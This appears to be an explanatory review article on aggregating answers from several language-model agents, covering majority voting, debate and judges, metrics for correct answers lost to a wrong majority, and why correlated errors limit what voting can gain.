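# Combining the answers of several language-model agents without losing correct minority answers

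## How several agents' answers become one

A language model that answers the same question twice may give two different answers, and different models often disagree. Many systems make use of this by asking several models the same question, or asking one model several times, and combining the answers into one. An *agent* is a language model, with its prompt and tools, that produces one answer to the question. A *panel* is the set of agents whose answers a system combines. Combining often helps, but the system can report a wrong answer even when some of the agents got the question right.

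*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) includes a puzzle that asks how many turns a small circle makes when it rolls, without slipping, once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels along a circle with a radius of four small radii, and that path is four times as long as the small circumference. Suppose five agents get this question with the options 2, 3, 4 and 6. Two answer 4, and three answer 3, a tempting mistake because the large circumference is three times the small one. The system then has five *candidates*, each consisting of one agent's answer and its reasoning, and has to report one number.

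A *majority vote* reports the answer that the most agents gave, here 3, even if fewer than half gave it. Alternatively, a *judge*, which is another language model, can read the candidate answers and select or rank them. The judge might pick 4 if it follows the geometry, or 3 if it makes the same mistake as the three agents. When the agents do not all give the same answer, the vote is a *split vote*. A split vote is a *minority-correct case* if the most common answer is wrong and a less common one is right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different vendors debated 1,754 questions. The vote ended two to one on 686 of them, and the lone agent was right in 175 of those, about one in four.

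### Where a right answer can disappear

The answer 4 can fail to reach the user for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A group may get a question wrong because no agent produced the correct answer. This is a failure of *generation*, and a rule that only picks among the candidates can't fix it. The share of questions on which at least one agent is right, the *oracle accuracy*, is therefore the upper limit on the accuracy of any such rule. Whether any agent finds the correct answer depends a good deal on how the agents start. Kaesberg (2024) observed in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* that when agents take turns, the later ones tend to polish the first agent's solution instead of trying their own. In a variant, every agent drafted its first answer alone and then saw only the answers from the previous round. Mean accuracy on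 StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, rose from 58.3% to 65.7%.

Many systems then add a *discussion*, in which the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. A right answer that one agent holds may spread to the others, or that agent may give it up. If the two agents on 4 read three fluent arguments for 3 and switch, the final tally is unanimous for 3 and the right answer is gone. Someone who logs only the final answers will then wrongly conclude that no agent ever produced it.

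The last stage is *selection*. Two agents still give the correct answer, 4, but the rule selects 3. A better rule could select 4 without any new answers from the panel.

### Self-consistency, debate and judges

Voting over a language model's answers goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Researchers already knew that a model does better when it writes out its reasoning before answering ("chain of thought"), but the usual practice was to generate one such chain, always taking the likeliest next word. Wang and colleagues sampled many chains with some randomness, ignored the reasoning and kept the commonest final answer. For sampled answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method reports the answer a that maximises

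Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where the term 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the i-th sample gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, accuracy on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do. This assumption fails on the circle puzzle, where the faulty chains agree because they make the same attractive mistake. Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to samples that the model assigned a higher probability, adjusted for length, but this scored 74.1%, no better than plain counting. The model assigned nearly the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

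Debate came a year later, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone. It then reads the other agents' responses and updates its answer, and this step can be repeated. With three copies of one ChatGPT model and two rounds, debate reached 82% accuracy on arithmetic expressions, compared with 69% for a majority vote and 67% for a single agent. On GSM8K, debate scored 85%, a majority vote 81% and a single agent 77%, but these figures come from only a hundred problems and each has a margin of about four points, so they are weak evidence for that ordering. In one printed exchange, three agents gave three different answers to a question about a cube, one of them right, and a round later all three gave the right one. The paper also reports debates that settled on a wrong answer, which the agents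 then confidently affirmed.

In the same year, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied language models as judges, a cheap substitute for human ratings of chatbots. It described three methods: the judge compares two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer against a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result greatly improved the reputation of language-model judges, but it measures how well they predict which reply people like, not how well they pick the correct answer. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and supplying a reference solution cut them to 3. In one example,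 GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* combined debate with a judge. Two agents argue opposite sides, and after each round the judge decides whether the right answer has emerged. If the rounds run out, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. On 200 questions like the circle puzzle, GPT-3.5 alone scored 26.0%, self-consistency 29.5%, and debate with a judge 37.0%. Voting by self-consistency gained 3.5 points, compared with almost 18 for PaLM on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but one would expect a small gain on questions chosen for having a tempting wrong answer.

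### Voting is still the usual last step

Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) reports that most systems of this kind finish with a majority vote, a judge, or a *consensus* rule, under which the discussion runs until no agent objects to the answer. The majority vote remains the default. He and colleagues describe debate followed by a majority vote as the standard pipeline, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) calls the vote the default way to combine many samples when there are no labelled answers to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also treats it as the standard for its own rules to beat. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026), a newer proposal, measures its rule by how many correct answers it recovers that the vote missed, and how many of the vote's correct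 answers it keeps.

Applied systems also use voting, with small differences that can affect the result. *AppCopilot* (2025), which operates a mobile phone, has several agents propose each action and chooses the most common action type. *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for agents, prompts a model to check whether at least two of three answers mean the same thing and, if so, to ignore any outlier. *KohakuRAG* (2026), which answers questions from documents, can drop blank responses before counting votes. With that setting, a single run's answer wins even if the other four runs abstain.

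*EMS* (2026) keeps the vote and tries only to call fewer agents. It calls them one at a time and stops once the remaining votes can no longer change the result. In the circle example, if the three agents with the wrong answer come first, the system stops before either of the other two has answered. The reported answer is the same as under a full vote, but no agent ever produces the right answer, and the record doesn't show that the panel would have split.

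Majority voting remains in use partly because it is simple, but there is also decent evidence for it. *Debate or Vote*, a comparison across seven language benchmarks, found that majority voting alone accounts for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues point to recent work in which plain debate often does worse than a simple vote despite using more computation.

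### Changing the rule and leaving the rest alone

Most studies change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what the decision rule contributes. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) varied only that rule. They compared seven rules and report that, relative to the other rules, voting rules improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks and consensus rules by 2.8% on knowledge tasks. Kaesberg's thesis gives results for each task and adds a judge.

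All agents in the thesis ran the same Llama 3 model, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and each had its own persona. Under the voting rules, they discussed for three rounds, wrote final answers and then voted. Depending on the rule, each agent picked one answer, ranked the answers, divided up to 25 points among them, or listed every answer it approved of. Under the consensus rules, the agents spoke in turn, each agreeing or disagreeing with the one before, until half, two thirds or all of them agreed. The judge read the final answers after three rounds and wrote its own, so it was not strictly choosing among them. Each test set contributed 152 to 375 questions, and every configuration ran three times.

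The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, where it shows a word-overlap score. "One agent" is a single model that reasons step by step. The vote and consensus columns average the scores of the rules in each family, excluding approval voting because it so often failed to produce a winner.

| Test | 8B: one agent | 8B: vote | 8B: consensus | 8B: judge | 70B: one agent | 70B: vote | 70B: consensus | 70B: judge |
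|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 53.7 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 33.5 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GPQA (expert-written science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding facts in a text) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 57.2 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 |
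| StrategyQA (multi-step yes or no) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.3 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 |
| Math-lvl-5 (advanced maths) | 8.7 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 9.2 | 26.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 |

The two headline figures come from the 8B model's results. Voting beats consensus by an average of 13.2 percentage points on SQuAD 2.0, StrategyQA and MuSR, while consensus leads by an average of 2.8 points on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. But MuSR accounts for two thirds of the 13.2 points, and Kaesberg warns that the small model had trouble following the prompt on MuSR, both under the consensus rules and when it answered alone. The 70B model had no such trouble. With that model, consensus slightly beats voting on MuSR, and the two averages shrink to 4.4 and 0.7 points. Many of the remaining differences are no larger than the variation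 between runs.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 is more reliable, at about 13 points for both model sizes. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, which the agents are supposed to recognize. Consensus did better on these, but voting did better on the answerable questions, which are more numerous. Kaesberg's explanation is that the unanswerable questions mislead one agent into proposing an answer that others then vote for, whereas a consensus needs several agents in a row to accept it. So the better rule can depend on the kind of question even within one test set.

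The "one agent" column may be the most sobering for builders. With the larger model, a single agent beats the average of every family of rules on five of the seven tests, and on advanced maths the voting panels score less than half as much as a single agent. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the numbers will not carry over, but it should still be worth comparing a panel with a single agent.

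The experiment does not quite isolate the effect of the selection rule, though, because a consensus rule also decides when discussion stops. On MMLU with the small model, 80% of the majority-consensus discussions ended in the first round, while the voting panels always had three rounds. The voting methods are therefore easier to compare with one another. On MMLU with the large model, single votes, rankings and points scored similarly, at 75.5%, 73.3% and 72.5%. Approval voting scored only 50.2% because the agents approved of nearly every answer, and the resulting ties often left the panel without a decision. A cleaner test keeps the candidate answers fixed and changes only the rule. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports such a test, in which rules that combine vote counts with a judge's ranking beat a plain majority vote.

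### Questions with one checkable answer

Researchers can tell that a majority is wrong only if they know the right answer. Most of this research therefore uses what Tillmann calls a narrow definition of problem-solving, in which the system answers a benchmark question and the researcher compares its answer with a known correct one. Voting also requires answers that can match. Wang and colleagues restrict their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, though they say a good test of whether two texts agree would extend it to other questions. Du and colleagues left the majority vote out of their tests on writing biographies because the responses were not easy to compare. Even short answers can be written in different ways. The prompt in *D-Mem* specifies that "Jan 2023" and "January 2023" are the same answer, and a program that counted them separately could turn a majority into a tie.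 When answers are quantities, a system may combine them instead of choosing one. *AppCopilot* merges the agents' proposed screen positions into a central point, which may be a spot that no agent proposed.

"Minority" here means only that the agents are outnumbered. Five copies of the same model can split three to two on the circle puzzle because of random sampling alone. The term does not cover minority opinions among people, such as a small group's view on a political or moral question, where there may be no answer key and the aim might be to represent the disagreement instead of resolving it.

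## Measuring how often a correct answer is outvoted

A team that runs a panel of agents usually knows how often the reported answer is right. This figure doesn't distinguish errors that a better selection rule would have avoided from errors that no selection rule could fix. To separate them, the team has to check each agent's answer and count how often the reported answer was wrong even though at least one agent was right.

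### Recording and sorting the answers

The log should record each agent's answer before discussion, its answer afterwards, and the answer the system reported. In the debates that He and colleagues ran, the agents first answered alone, and in each later round they had to state whether they had changed position and why. With such a log, researchers can tell whether the panel never had the right answer or lost it during the discussion.

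Next, the team needs the right answers for a sample of questions. Labelling is the expensive part, so the team can focus it on questions with split votes. A rule that acts only on split votes never changes a unanimous one, so labels for the split questions are enough to measure what the rule gains or loses. The team still needs labels for a smaller random sample of the unanimous questions to estimate how often the whole panel is wrong. Questions on which the agents disagreed at first and agreed later count as split here.

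The team can then sort the questions. Take an invented panel that answers 1,000 questions and splits on 300 of them:

| How the panel voted | Questions | Majority vote | Could another selection rule fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, right | 640 | right | nothing to fix |
| Unanimous, wrong | 60 | wrong | no |
| Split, majority right | 190 | right | nothing to fix |
| Split, minority right | 70 | wrong | yes |
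| Split, neither right | 40 | wrong | no |

The majority vote scores 83.0%. Of its 170 errors, 70 are failures of selection. The other 100 are failures of generation if the table uses the agents' first answers. If it uses their answers after discussion, some of the 100 may be questions that an agent first answered correctly before changing its answer, so it helps to make one table from the answers before discussion and another from those after.

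### Oracle accuracy and its limits

Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if agent j answers question i correctly and 0 otherwise. Over N questions, oracle accuracy is

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ,

so a question counts as soon as one agent gets it right. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a study of financial reasoning, computes this figure only after freezing every output, and warns that it relies on the answer key and so describes no system that anyone could deploy. In the invented example it is 90.0%, which is 7.0 points above the majority vote. Those 7.0 points are simply the 70 minority-correct cases divided by 1,000.

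The gap depends on which answers are counted. Using the votes after debate, He and colleagues found a gap of 10.0 points. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* used the agents' initial answers and found a gap of 13 to 14 points on medical questions. The initial answers include correct ones that agents dropped during discussion.

A large gap doesn't mean that a good rule could recover most of it. If five agents guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), but no rule could identify which one. On a yes-no question, every split vote contains the right answer, whatever the agents know. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) examines whether such gaps reflect real specialization among models or sampling noise.

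Oracle accuracy also rises with the number of agents, so gaps are only comparable between panels of the same size. For repeated samples from one model, *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) gives a formula that corrects for this. If c of n logged answers are right, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one right answer is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. With two right answers among five, as in the circle puzzle, a random three include a right one 90% of the time. A majority vote among those three would be right only 30% of the time, when both correct answers happen to be in the draw.

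The majority vote is also not always the right baseline, because an audit that leaves out the best single agent can make a poor panel look successful. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), a selector chose among the answers of seven models and reached 96.2%, 7.6 points above the most common answer, recovering 67.7% of the distance to the oracle. The best of the seven models scored 95.3% alone, so the selector and the six other models added less than one point. The most common answer scored almost seven points below that model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar shortfall for voting across ten benchmarks, where the most common answer in selected five-model panels was right 78.1% of the time and the best single member 84.7%.

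### Correct flips and wrong flips

Suppose the team now tries a rule that sometimes overturns the vote. A *correct flip* replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, and a *wrong flip* replaces a right majority answer with a wrong one. He and colleagues define

net gain = (correct flips − wrong flips) / all questions,

flip precision = correct flips / (correct flips + wrong flips).

The denominator of net gain includes the unanimous questions, so net gain equals the change in the system's accuracy. Flip precision excludes flips from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect the score.

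In the invented example, the rule flips 60 of the 300 split votes: 35 correctly, 15 wrongly and 10 with no effect. The net gain is (35 − 15)/1,000, or 2.0 points, which raises accuracy from 83.0% to 85.0%. Flip precision is 35/50, or 70%. The rule recovers half of the 70 outvoted right answers, but it closes only 2.0 points of the 7.0-point gap to the oracle because its wrong flips lose 15 answers that the majority had right.

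Each wrong flip cancels one correct flip, so a rule helps only if its correct flips outnumber its wrong ones. A rule that always sided with the minority would recover all 70 correct minority answers here but lose 190 correct majority answers, for a net loss of 12.0 points. He and colleagues tried this rule on real debates and report a loss of 19.16 points, from 175 correct flips and 511 wrong ones. Those two counts add up to all 686 split votes, so they include no splits where both sides were wrong. If there were any, the true loss was somewhat smaller, though still large.

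More cautious rules can fail in the same way. The choice between majority and minority matters on 260 of the invented questions, and the majority is right on 190 of those (73%). A judge that picks the right side 70% of the time, whichever side that is, recovers 49 of the 70 correct answers that were outvoted but overturns 57 of the 190 correct majorities, so accuracy falls by 0.8 points. The judge would have to be right about 73% of the time to break even. He et al. had a judge like this, which recovered 70 correct answers but lost 94.

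*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* proves a general version of this relationship for models that each have some success rate on a question. The gap between a rule and the oracle equals the share of questions where the choice matters, multiplied by how often the rule chooses badly on those questions. For the majority vote in the example, this gives 26% × 27%, the same 7.0 points.

All of this assumes that a wrong flip does as much harm as a correct flip does good. If the flips tended to replace "tumour" with "no tumour", for instance, a hospital might need to weight the two counts before subtracting.

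### How many flips are enough to trust

A rule with no real merit can still come out ahead by luck. The test for this ignores every question on which the old and new rules are both right or both wrong, since these can't show which is better. If the new rule were no better than the vote, each remaining flip would be equally likely to be correct or wrong, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then typically be about the square root of their sum, which gives

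z = (correct flips − wrong flips) / √(correct flips + wrong flips).

This is McNemar's test. For 35 against 15, z is 20/√50, or about 2.8. Fifty fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the net gain is still rather uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

Suppose the team had labelled only 200 questions and found 7 correct flips and 3 wrong ones. Net gain is again 2.0 points and flip precision is again 70%, but z is only 4/√10, or about 1.3. Ten tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. The interval for net gain runs from roughly −1 to +5 points, so the rule might well be harmful.

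Someone who ignored the pairing and compared 83.0% with 85.0% as if they came from two separate sets of 1,000 questions would get a z of only 1.2 and might abandon a useful rule. The test also assumes that questions are independent. Ten rewordings of one question are closer to one independent observation than to ten, so *Wavering Oracles* treats related questions as a group. Its interval for the 7.6-point gain runs from 5.1 to 10.7.

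### An audit of medical systems

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive audit of suppressed minority answers. It ran six multi-agent systems on three sets of written medical questions and three sets of questions about medical images, with four language models for each kind of question, for a total of 14,400 cases. A separate model, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, checked the record at fixed steps and marked each of ten kinds of failure as present or absent.

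Its instructions allowed it to report a suppressed minority only when the agents disagreed, the minority was right, and the agent that merged the opinions or made the final decision rejected the minority's view in favor of the majority's wrong one. In one such case, the agents were asked whether the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged. The radiology agent correctly answered yes, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents answered no. The merging agent noted that imaging expertise was relevant but still adopted the majority's answer.

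Gu and colleagues report suppression in 514 of 10,056 audited cases (5.1%). These cases come from five of the six systems, with rates from 4.4% to 6.9%. Gu and colleagues excluded the sixth system, ReConcile, because it ends with a vote weighted by the agents' confidence, and a vote count includes no explanation to examine. The audit therefore covers only systems whose agents merge opinions in prose, and the suppression rate is missing for the one system that ends in a vote, where it would be most useful.

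The 5.1% rate may be too high or too low. Gu and colleagues gave clinicians 20 steps that the auditing model had flagged for suppression and 20 that it had not, with three clinicians judging each step. By majority vote, the clinicians rejected 6 of the 20 flags and found no missed cases. If 70% of all flags were correct, the rate would be about 3.6%. But 20 unflagged steps are too few to rule out a modest number of misses. If the auditing model had missed suppression in 1% of the remaining cases, that would add about 95 cases. The clinicians also agreed only moderately with one another on this failure.

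The auditing model also had to work out for itself which side was right, because its prompt includes the question, any image and the record of the discussion, but no answer key. Of the panels it audited, those running on the same model, Gemini-3-Flash, had the lowest rates, at 1.1% on written questions and 2.8% on images. Gemini-3-Flash was also by far the most accurate model on the hardest written questions, which may explain much of this. Still, a model that makes the same mistake as a panel is unlikely to detect that the panel outvoted the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions with known answers, a short script that compares each agent's letter with the key would avoid the problem.

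By design, the audit can't flag a unanimous error. If no agent disagrees, there is no minority to suppress, and the prompt instructs the auditing model to mark such cases as no failure. In one example, three agents gave the same wrong answer about a patient with cirrhosis, and the auditing model passed the case. When MedAgents, one of the systems, ran on Qwen-3, a small open model, it got 85 of 100 questions wrong on the difficult MedXpertQA set, and the audit flagged only 12. A low rate of suppression may just mean that the agents rarely had the right answer to suppress.

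An earlier version of the paper sorted cases into four patterns. It put an average of 24% to 38% of each system's cases under "negative majority assimilation", in which a correct minority gives in to a wrong majority. On MedXpertQA, the figure was 75% to 82% for five of the six systems, within a few points of their overall error rates. The category therefore probably included nearly every wrong answer, even when no agent had dissented, which makes the later figure of 5.1% a much better guide.

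### Tuning, ties and new agents

Choosing a rule's settings on the questions used to test it makes a positive net gain easy to get. He et al. trained a classifier to decide when to overturn the vote, and scored each question with a version that had not trained on it. But they tried 91 cut-offs for each dataset and kept the one with the highest net gain on those same questions. One dataset had only 33 split votes. They acknowledge that lucky cut-offs may account for part of the gains. When they used a single cut-off for all six datasets, also chosen on the test questions, net gain fell from 1.71 to 1.08 points.

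The remedy is to fix every setting on one set of questions and count flips on another. *Wavering Oracles* goes further and holds out whole families of related questions, so that the selector can't benefit from having seen a near-copy. The single agent used for comparison should also be chosen on separate questions. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) generally picks the member that does best on the same questions it uses for scoring, which inflates that member's measured accuracy, but it also checks the results when the member is chosen on other questions.

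How often a correct answer is counted as outvoted also depends on how a paper defines a winning answer and handles ties. Suppose two of five agents give the correct answer and the other three give three different wrong ones. The correct answer is the most common, but fewer than half the agents gave it, so some papers count the vote as a success and others as a failure. In the five-model panels of *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, requiring more than half the votes lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 72.4% on the same set of answers. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* also requires more than half and counts even splits as wrong, so a panel of two can never beat its better member. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* breaks ties at random and averages over the possible outcomes.

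Any of these conventions is defensible, but the old and new rules must be scored under the same one. If the audit counts every two-two tie as an error for the majority vote, a new rule can gain "correct flips" just by breaking the ties at random. It is safer to list ties as a separate group and report the net gain with and without them.

A result for one set of agents and questions may not hold for another. In He and colleagues' debates, the minority was right in 47% of split votes on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, but in only 14% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. By their counts, a judge that picked the right side 75% of the time would help greatly on the first set but do harm on the second, where the majority is already right 86% of the time. The judge's reliability can also change. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*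 found that how well the same judge ranked candidate answers depended on which model wrote them. A team that replaces an agent therefore needs a new labelled sample to check whether the old net gain still holds.

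## Why agents are often wrong together

A majority vote can correct one agent's mistake only if most of the other agents don't make the same mistake. The classical argument for voting assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but language models tend to make the same ones, so adding agents often helps much less than that argument implies.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the argument in 1785. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct, and it has two conditions. Every voter must be right with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The voters' errors must also be independent, so that finding out that one voter is wrong doesn't change the odds that another is. Under these conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the majority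 becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For n voters, the chance of a correct majority is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, exactly three of them are right on 30.9% of questions, four on 36.0% and all five on 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 25 such agents, the majority would be right 98.3% of the time.

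### What a shared misconception does to the vote

Agents choosing between two options can still each be right 70% of the time without being independent. Suppose a shared misconception leaves each agent right only 20% of the time on 20% of questions, and each is right 82.5% of the time on the other 80%. Individual accuracy is still 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 82.5% = 70%, but a majority of five is right on only 5.8% of the misconception questions and 95.9% of the rest.

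| | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is right | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Majority of 5 is right | 83.7% | 77.9% |
| Majority of 25 is right | 98.3% | 80.0% |
| Right answer outvoted, 5 agents | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Right answer outvoted, 25 agents | 1.7% | 19.9% |
| No agent right, 5 agents | 0.2% | 6.6% |

No number of agents takes the second panel past 80%, because a large enough majority is wrong on every misconception question.

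With five agents, the two panels outvote the right answer about equally often. In the second panel, most of these cases (12.3% of all questions) are misconception questions on which one or two agents avoided the mistake. The rest (3.2%) are due to chance. Adding agents removes the chance cases but makes the misconception cases more common, because a larger panel is more likely both to include an agent that avoids the misconception and to outvote it. If adding agents doesn't reduce the share of questions on which the right answer is outvoted, shared errors are a likely reason.

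Unanimity is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct. When all five agents agree, they are right 98.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 82.3% of the time in the panel with the misconception.

The 80% limit is an instance of a general result. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same misleading evidence, so consulting more jurors doesn't help. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is 80% in the worked example.

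Considering the misconception questions separately does not make the theorem apply. Errors on those questions are independent of one another, but each agent is wrong more often than right, so the first condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension: holding more of the voters' common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but also makes it more likely that the voters are incompetent in the resulting circumstances.

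### Where shared errors come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake common in that text can end up in models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

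Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company, so a panel of the best available models may share more errors than a panel of weaker ones. Part of this effect may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two accurate models will often give the same right answer when the key is wrong, and both will be marked wrong.

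A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even stronger agreement, with the models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Models from the same family can make the same mistakes and together outvote a correct model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family. On 2.5% of questions, the best model was right but the vote was wrong, which the paper attributes to correlated errors within that family. The five models can decide the vote, even though they are a minority, when the other 12 disagree with one another.

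*Post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is another likely source of shared errors, because developers use similar methods and reward similar responses. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) cites earlier research in which post-training made a model's most common answer more dominant. That would make repeated samples from one model more alike, but it is less direct evidence that post-training makes different developers' models alike.

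Agents can also be wrong together because they share a prompt. If a system gives every agent the same ambiguous instruction or outdated document, it can mislead them all in the same way. Using models from different companies won't correct a wrong figure in a document they all rely on.

### Why more samples of one model settle on one answer

Repeated samples of one model share its training and usually its prompt, and differ only through random word choices. Suppose a model gives the circle puzzle's tempting answer, 3, in 45% of samples, the right answer, 4, in 35%, and 6 in 20%. With more samples, each answer's share tends to get closer to these percentages, so 3 becomes more likely to win a vote. A vote among 100 samples is right only about 13% of the time, compared with 35% for a single sample, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. Yet ten samples include at least one 4 almost 99%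 of the time.

This follows from the law of large numbers and doesn't require the samples to influence one another. Bay and Yearick show that the vote converges to the model's most common answer, so its accuracy on a benchmark converges to the share of questions where that answer is right. They tested this on 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), using 256 samples per problem from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and then barely changed, although the right answer appeared at least once on 88% of the problems.

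Voting therefore helped this model a great deal before it stopped helping. The model gave the right answer in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems. Voting still reached 45% accuracy because the wrong answers were often scattered, which let a right answer win with less than half the votes. A panel's accuracy therefore depends on how concentrated its wrong answers are, as well as how many it gives. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover this effect because it assumes only two options.

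Larger models narrow the gap on the same problems but don't close it. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) drew nine samples per problem from GPT-4.1-mini and from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, the right answer appeared but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems.

A model's wrong answers may cluster more when it reasons at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found this in all ten of its comparisons of the same models with and without reasoning. The practical effect is less clear. Voting had seemed to help three times as much without reasoning, but the researchers withdrew that result because it disappeared once they accounted for how much room each version had to improve.

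On hard questions, taking more samples and voting can make a right answer less likely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote among 64 samples with a single sample on difficult science problems. For the small models tested, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most of the problems. Neither the agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its next word could identify the problems where voting helps, so neither could be used to decide when to vote.

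### Counting effective votes

A standard way to summarise shared errors comes from survey research. The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out how much less a pollster learns from ten people in one household than from ten people in ten households, and the same calculation applies to a panel of agents.

Record each agent's errors as a list of ones (wrong) and zeros (right), compute the correlation between the lists for every pair of agents, and call the average φ̄. If n agents each have accuracy s and their errors are independent, the number of right answers on a question has variance n·s(1 − s). Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)φ̄. The *effective number of votes* is the number of agents divided by this factor:

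n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ̄).

n_eff equals n when there is no correlation and 1 when correlation is perfect. If the average correlation φ̄ is positive, n_eff cannot exceed 1/φ̄, however many agents the team adds.

In the panel with the shared misconception, two agents are both right on 55.25% of questions, compared with 49% if they were independent. Their correlation is (0.5525 − 0.49)/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.30. Five such agents provide 2.3 effective votes, and adding more cannot raise this above 3.4.

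The effective number of votes describes how much the tally varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. For example, two panels could each have three agents, with every agent wrong half the time. In the first panel, either exactly two agents or none are wrong on each question, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. In the second, either exactly one agent or all three are wrong, again with four equally likely patterns. Any two agents' errors are uncorrelated in both panels, so both have three effective votes. But the first panel's majority is right 25% of the time and the second's 75%.

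Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine how often all the models in a panel are wrong together. All 67 models tested, including leading ones from 2026, missed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, none was missed by every model in multiple-choice form, but ten were when Chen removed the options. Lucky guesses probably explain much of this difference.

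### Nine models, about two votes

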